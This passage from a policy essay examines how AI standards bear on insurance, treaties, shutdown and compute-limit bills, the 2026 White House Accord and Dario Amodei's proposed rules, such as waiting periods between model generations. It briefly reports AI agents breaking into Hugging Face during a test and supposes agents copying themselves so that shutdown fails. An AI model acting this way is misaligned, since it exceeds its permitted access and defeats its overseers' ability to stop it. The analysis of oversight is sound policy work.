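Insurers have a stronger reason than most certifiers to care whether a standard works, because they pay when it fails. But they don't yet seem to know much about what they are covering. Much of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

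An insurer also learns little from each customer's certificate about losses that strike many customers at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the claims come from a flaw in one shared model, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so the second pattern is a real concern. For the largest risks, including loss of control over AI, they propose special arrangements, such as government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company and several co-authors work for insurers, so they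 have an interest in the market they want to build, though they are frank about what it can't cover.

**International agreements.** Two governments that agree to restrain a kind of AI need a shared definition of it. Cihon adds that standards can let rival laboratories be partly open with one another. If a developer credibly commits to a named safety standard, its rivals learn something about its practices without learning how to copy its models. The rivals still need inspections to know whether the commitment is genuine.

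Standards bodies are not neutral either. Mueller and Yoo recall a Wall Street Journal report about a leadership election at 3GPP, the group that develops mobile phone standards. One candidate was from the Chinese company Huawei, and representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to record proof that they had voted as instructed. Mueller and Yoo still think private standards have a better chance than treaties, since governments have failed for years to agree on simpler subjects such as data flows. But unlike a voluntary standard, a treaty can bind governments that distrust each other, so it makes more sense to draw on standards when writing an agreement than to use them in place of one.

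### Rules that need few standards

Some rules avoid most of this dependence by relying on quantities that are easy to count. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the same Broadband Breakfast article describes, would require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. It would apply if the computing used to train a system cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

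An accountant could determine most of the facts needed to apply this bill, but criteria that are easy to measure can miss the danger. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, yet it might not have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outsiders, whereas the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Because of the second limit, the bill would also not cover a model that a developer used only to build its successors.

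Even a shutdown order needs technical detail. If an agent has copied itself to other computers, stopping the original leaves the copies running. Somebody has to specify which copies developers must be able to find, how quickly they must stop them and how often they must practise doing so.

Banning superintelligent AI could require a harder measurement than most standards do, even though a ban looks simpler. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently. Casar described the target as "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. To enforce a ban in those terms, an official would have to judge whether people could control a model before anyone had built it.

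The government could avoid this difficulty by banning all training runs above a fixed amount of computing. Inspectors could check compliance from records of chips and electricity, and would need only a short standard for how to count computing. The limit would stop some harmless models and allow dangerous ones that developers had trained more efficiently. A government that feared catastrophe might reasonably accept these errors, since a crude rule that it can enforce now may be better than a precise one that arrives too late. This is the best argument against treating standards as indispensable. It is less convincing as a permanent policy, because officials would eventually have to decide which projects could resume, which would require evidence about the models themselves.

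### The White House Accord and Amodei's proposals

The United States now has a voluntary agreement among developers and a detailed proposal to replace such agreements with law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures all concern who does the checking, and unless the companies also agree on the auditor's criteria, each can choose its own, and a clean report from one will not mean the same as one from another.

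The Accord has no legal force, but a precise public promise can gain some. Mueller and Yoo point out that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and suggest that this could include false claims to follow a standard. If a company falsely claimed to meet a named standard, the agency could compare the claim with the standard's text, but it would have much more trouble assessing a promise to be responsible.

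Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that voluntary promises were not enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the Accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments. On 30 November he proposed five rules for Congress to adopt, which would depend on standards to different degrees.

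| Amodei's rule | What a standard would have to supply |
|---|---|
| Developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release | A list of risks to consider and what counts as adequate evidence |
| Government agencies or licensed third parties test models | The tests, the pass marks and the qualifications of the testers |
| Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's | The minimum they may see and what they may publish |
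| Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones | Which models count as new and more capable, and what counts as using one |
| The government can block training or use if capability passes set limits without matching safeguards | Measures of both capability and safeguards |

The final rule would need the most new standards work. It resembles OpenAI's proposed limit, and nobody has yet agreed on a way to compare a model's abilities with the strength of the protections around it. General standards would not fill this gap. ANSI, which promotes and sells standards, argues that they become more important as AI advances, but admits that none specifically addresses AI that improves itself beyond human intelligence.

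A waiting period between models is the most promising rule for recursive self-improvement because it requires little more than tracking dates. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, at most about four generations a year could build on one another, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow at most six. Evaluators would also have a fixed period to examine each model before it helped build its successor.

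A developer could still get around the rule by giving the previous model better tools, or by using an unfinished version of the new one and claiming that training had not ended. A short standard could close these gaps by defining when the waiting period begins and which research tasks are off limits. The rule would also not limit the size of each improvement, so it would slow the process without setting an upper bound.

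Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The trial is still worthwhile because it could show where the definitions fail before anyone writes them into law. It would also give a standards committee the kind of working example that ISO lacked when it planned its network architecture.

Amodei also answers two common objections to standards. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, so companies could not use a weak national standard to block stricter state laws. He would also leave companies liable for harm even when they had met the new requirements, whereas California's SB 813 includes a defence against such liability. A certificate without substance would therefore protect a company much less.

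Large companies' influence remains a concern. Anthropic already works with evaluators inside the company and assesses the risks of internal training, so a law based on its practices would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would hold back Chinese rivals. His proposals deserve the same suspicion as any rule that a leading company writes for its industry, though some would also delay Anthropic's own models.

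Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts thought the plan was too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

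Congress could enact the waiting period and the right of access for evaluators fairly soon, because both need only short definitions. The tests and capability limits would take longer. If Congress made them compulsory before anyone had agreed on the measurements, it would repeat the EU's mistake of setting legal deadlines for standards that did not exist. Congress could instead name an institute to write temporary tests and require developers to use them until better standards replaced them.
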